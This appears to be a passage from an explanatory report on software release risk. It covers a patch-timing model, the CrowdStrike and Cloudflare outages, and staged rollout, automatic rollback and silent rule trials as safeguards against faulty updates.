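Beattie and colleagues examined 136 publicly listed vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had patches. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, so the chance that a patch has an undiscovered fault (p_fail) starts at 17.9%. The median time to a public warning was 17.5 days, by which point ten of the 112 patches still had undiscovered faults and p_fail had fallen to 8.9%.

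The paper gives no general figure for p_breach, which depends on the site. If p_breach rises by 0.51 percentage points a day and a break-in costs the same as a faulty patch, the two risks are equal after 17.5 days, at 8.9%, and under the rule the administrator should then install the patch. For administrators who cannot estimate p_breach, the paper suggests waiting ten or thirty days, because the discovery of faulty patches slowed noticeably at those points.

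If the risk of a break-in rises ten times as fast, by 5.1 points a day, the crossing comes between day 1.75 and day 3.5, wherever the 20 warnings fall. A break-in that costs ten times as much has the same effect. If C times p_breach is already above 17.9% when the patch appears, the rule is to install it immediately.

This matters more now than in 2002, when research cited in the paper showed attacks peaking long after a patch's release. Attackers were exploiting the React flaw within days of its disclosure. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026) notes that attackers were already exploiting a flaw in Adobe's online shop software when Cloudflare released its emergency rule in September 2026. A ten-day wait is hard to justify for flaws that are exploited this quickly.

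The model also makes waiting look better than it is. Total risk is not generally lowest at the crossing point, although Beattie and colleagues say it is. In the example, installing on the first day carries a 17.9% risk of a faulty patch. Waiting until the crossing carries an 8.9% risk of a break-in plus an 8.9% risk of a faulty patch, so the expected loss is the same. Expected loss is lowest when one more day of waiting would add as much break-in risk as it would remove in patch risk, and this may come well before the crossing.

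Waiting to install an update also helps only if somebody else installs it first. Beattie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their advice would be much less effective if everyone followed it. No group of CrowdStrike customers got the update before the rest, because it went to all online computers with the affected versions. But the three outages became obvious within minutes, whereas the faulty patches of 2002 typically took weeks to come to light. Sending each update to a small group first, then waiting briefly before sending it to everyone else, would have prevented most of the damage.

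### Staged release, automatic reversal and silent trials

A staged release creates that first group deliberately. The company sends an update to a small share of its computers or customers, checks that everything still works, and then moves on to larger groups. Cloudflare already released its software this way, starting with its own employees and then customers on its free service.

The delay depends on the number of stages and the length of each check. *Scaling with safety* (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues) describes a Cloudflare check that measures the error rate over ten minutes, so five stages with one full check each would add 50 minutes. That is short compared with the 16 to 24 hours Sangfor needs to repair its safety classifier. But Cloudflare rebuilt its bot-detection file every five minutes, so several versions of such a file would have to move through the stages at once. This is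 feasible, since Cloudflare already overlaps releases of another of its systems, which had more than 50 releases in a single week.

Staging can only reveal faults that the first group to receive an update triggers. CrowdStrike followed its normal staged process when it released the sensor with the missing input in February. The fault stayed hidden until July because no pattern had used that input, so the patterns needed staging too.

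Automatic reversal restores the previous version when errors exceed a set limit. It delays a good update only if a false alarm stops it. Brahmbhatt and colleagues give an example limit of 0.1% of requests, averaged over ten minutes. If 28% of requests suddenly failed, the average would pass that limit in about two seconds, plus the time needed to collect the data. A fault that affected only 0.2% of requests would take five minutes to pass it. On 5 December, Cloudflare began reversing the change by hand 21 minutes after the first alarm. The company replays data from past incidents to test how quickly its automatic system would react.

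Reversing an update works well on servers the company can still reach. It would have done little for a computer stuck in a reboot loop, so CrowdStrike depends more on keeping the first stage of a rollout small.

Cloudflare normally runs new firewall rules in a silent trial for at least seven days, recording the requests they would have blocked before letting them block any. The trial can reveal harmless requests that a rule would block, which a check on server errors may miss. Uber uses a similar shadow mode for its safety classifier.

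A week is by far the longest of these delays, and Cloudflare often skips the trial in an emergency. Between August and mid-October 2026, it made five emergency releases whose new rules began blocking at once. But the six emergency rules Cloudflare released on 18 November 2026 for a flaw called Java4Shell only recorded matches by default because of the risk of false positives, according to Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Customers who wanted them to block attacks had to change the setting.

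Even a completed trial can miss problems. On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare reversed a change it had made to one of its rules three weeks earlier, even though a trial version had run silently first. Trials also need their own software, which can fail. The tool that Cloudflare switched off on 5 December was for testing new rules before their release.

### What the companies changed

CrowdStrike added the missing length check on 25 July 2024. Two days later it began using a build tool that checks the number of inputs in each template. The company now tests every new pattern, releases patterns in stages with a pause after each stage, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. It does not say how long the pauses last.

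Cloudflare stopped all changes to its network after the December outage while it improved its release systems. Part of that work caused another outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automatic clean-up job meant to replace a risky manual process. The job should have removed only the customer address ranges awaiting deletion, but a faulty query made it start removing every customer's address ranges.

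The job worked through the list gradually, so an engineer could stop it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of 4,306 ranges had gone offline. Restoring them took until 23:03, just over five hours after the failure began. (The report gives a total of six hours and seven minutes, which does not match its timeline.) The job had also deleted some customers' settings, so engineers could not simply undo the change. Undoing such a change quickly requires a saved copy of the earlier state, and Cloudflare was still building a system to provide one.

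Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May that the work was complete. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes in stages, monitors them and reverses them automatically. If software cannot read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. The company has also prepared emergency access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April.

If the last good bot-detection file is also unavailable, Cloudflare now lets traffic through without a bot score. This keeps websites online but removes a protection, which could help an attacker who found a way to trigger the failure. Since October 2026, customers have been able to write their own rules for requests that go unchecked when certain other detections fail, including those for prompt injection. For example, a bank might block such requests on its payment pages, while a newspaper might let them through.

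Cloudflare says that its internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly "in most cases". It does not list the exceptions.
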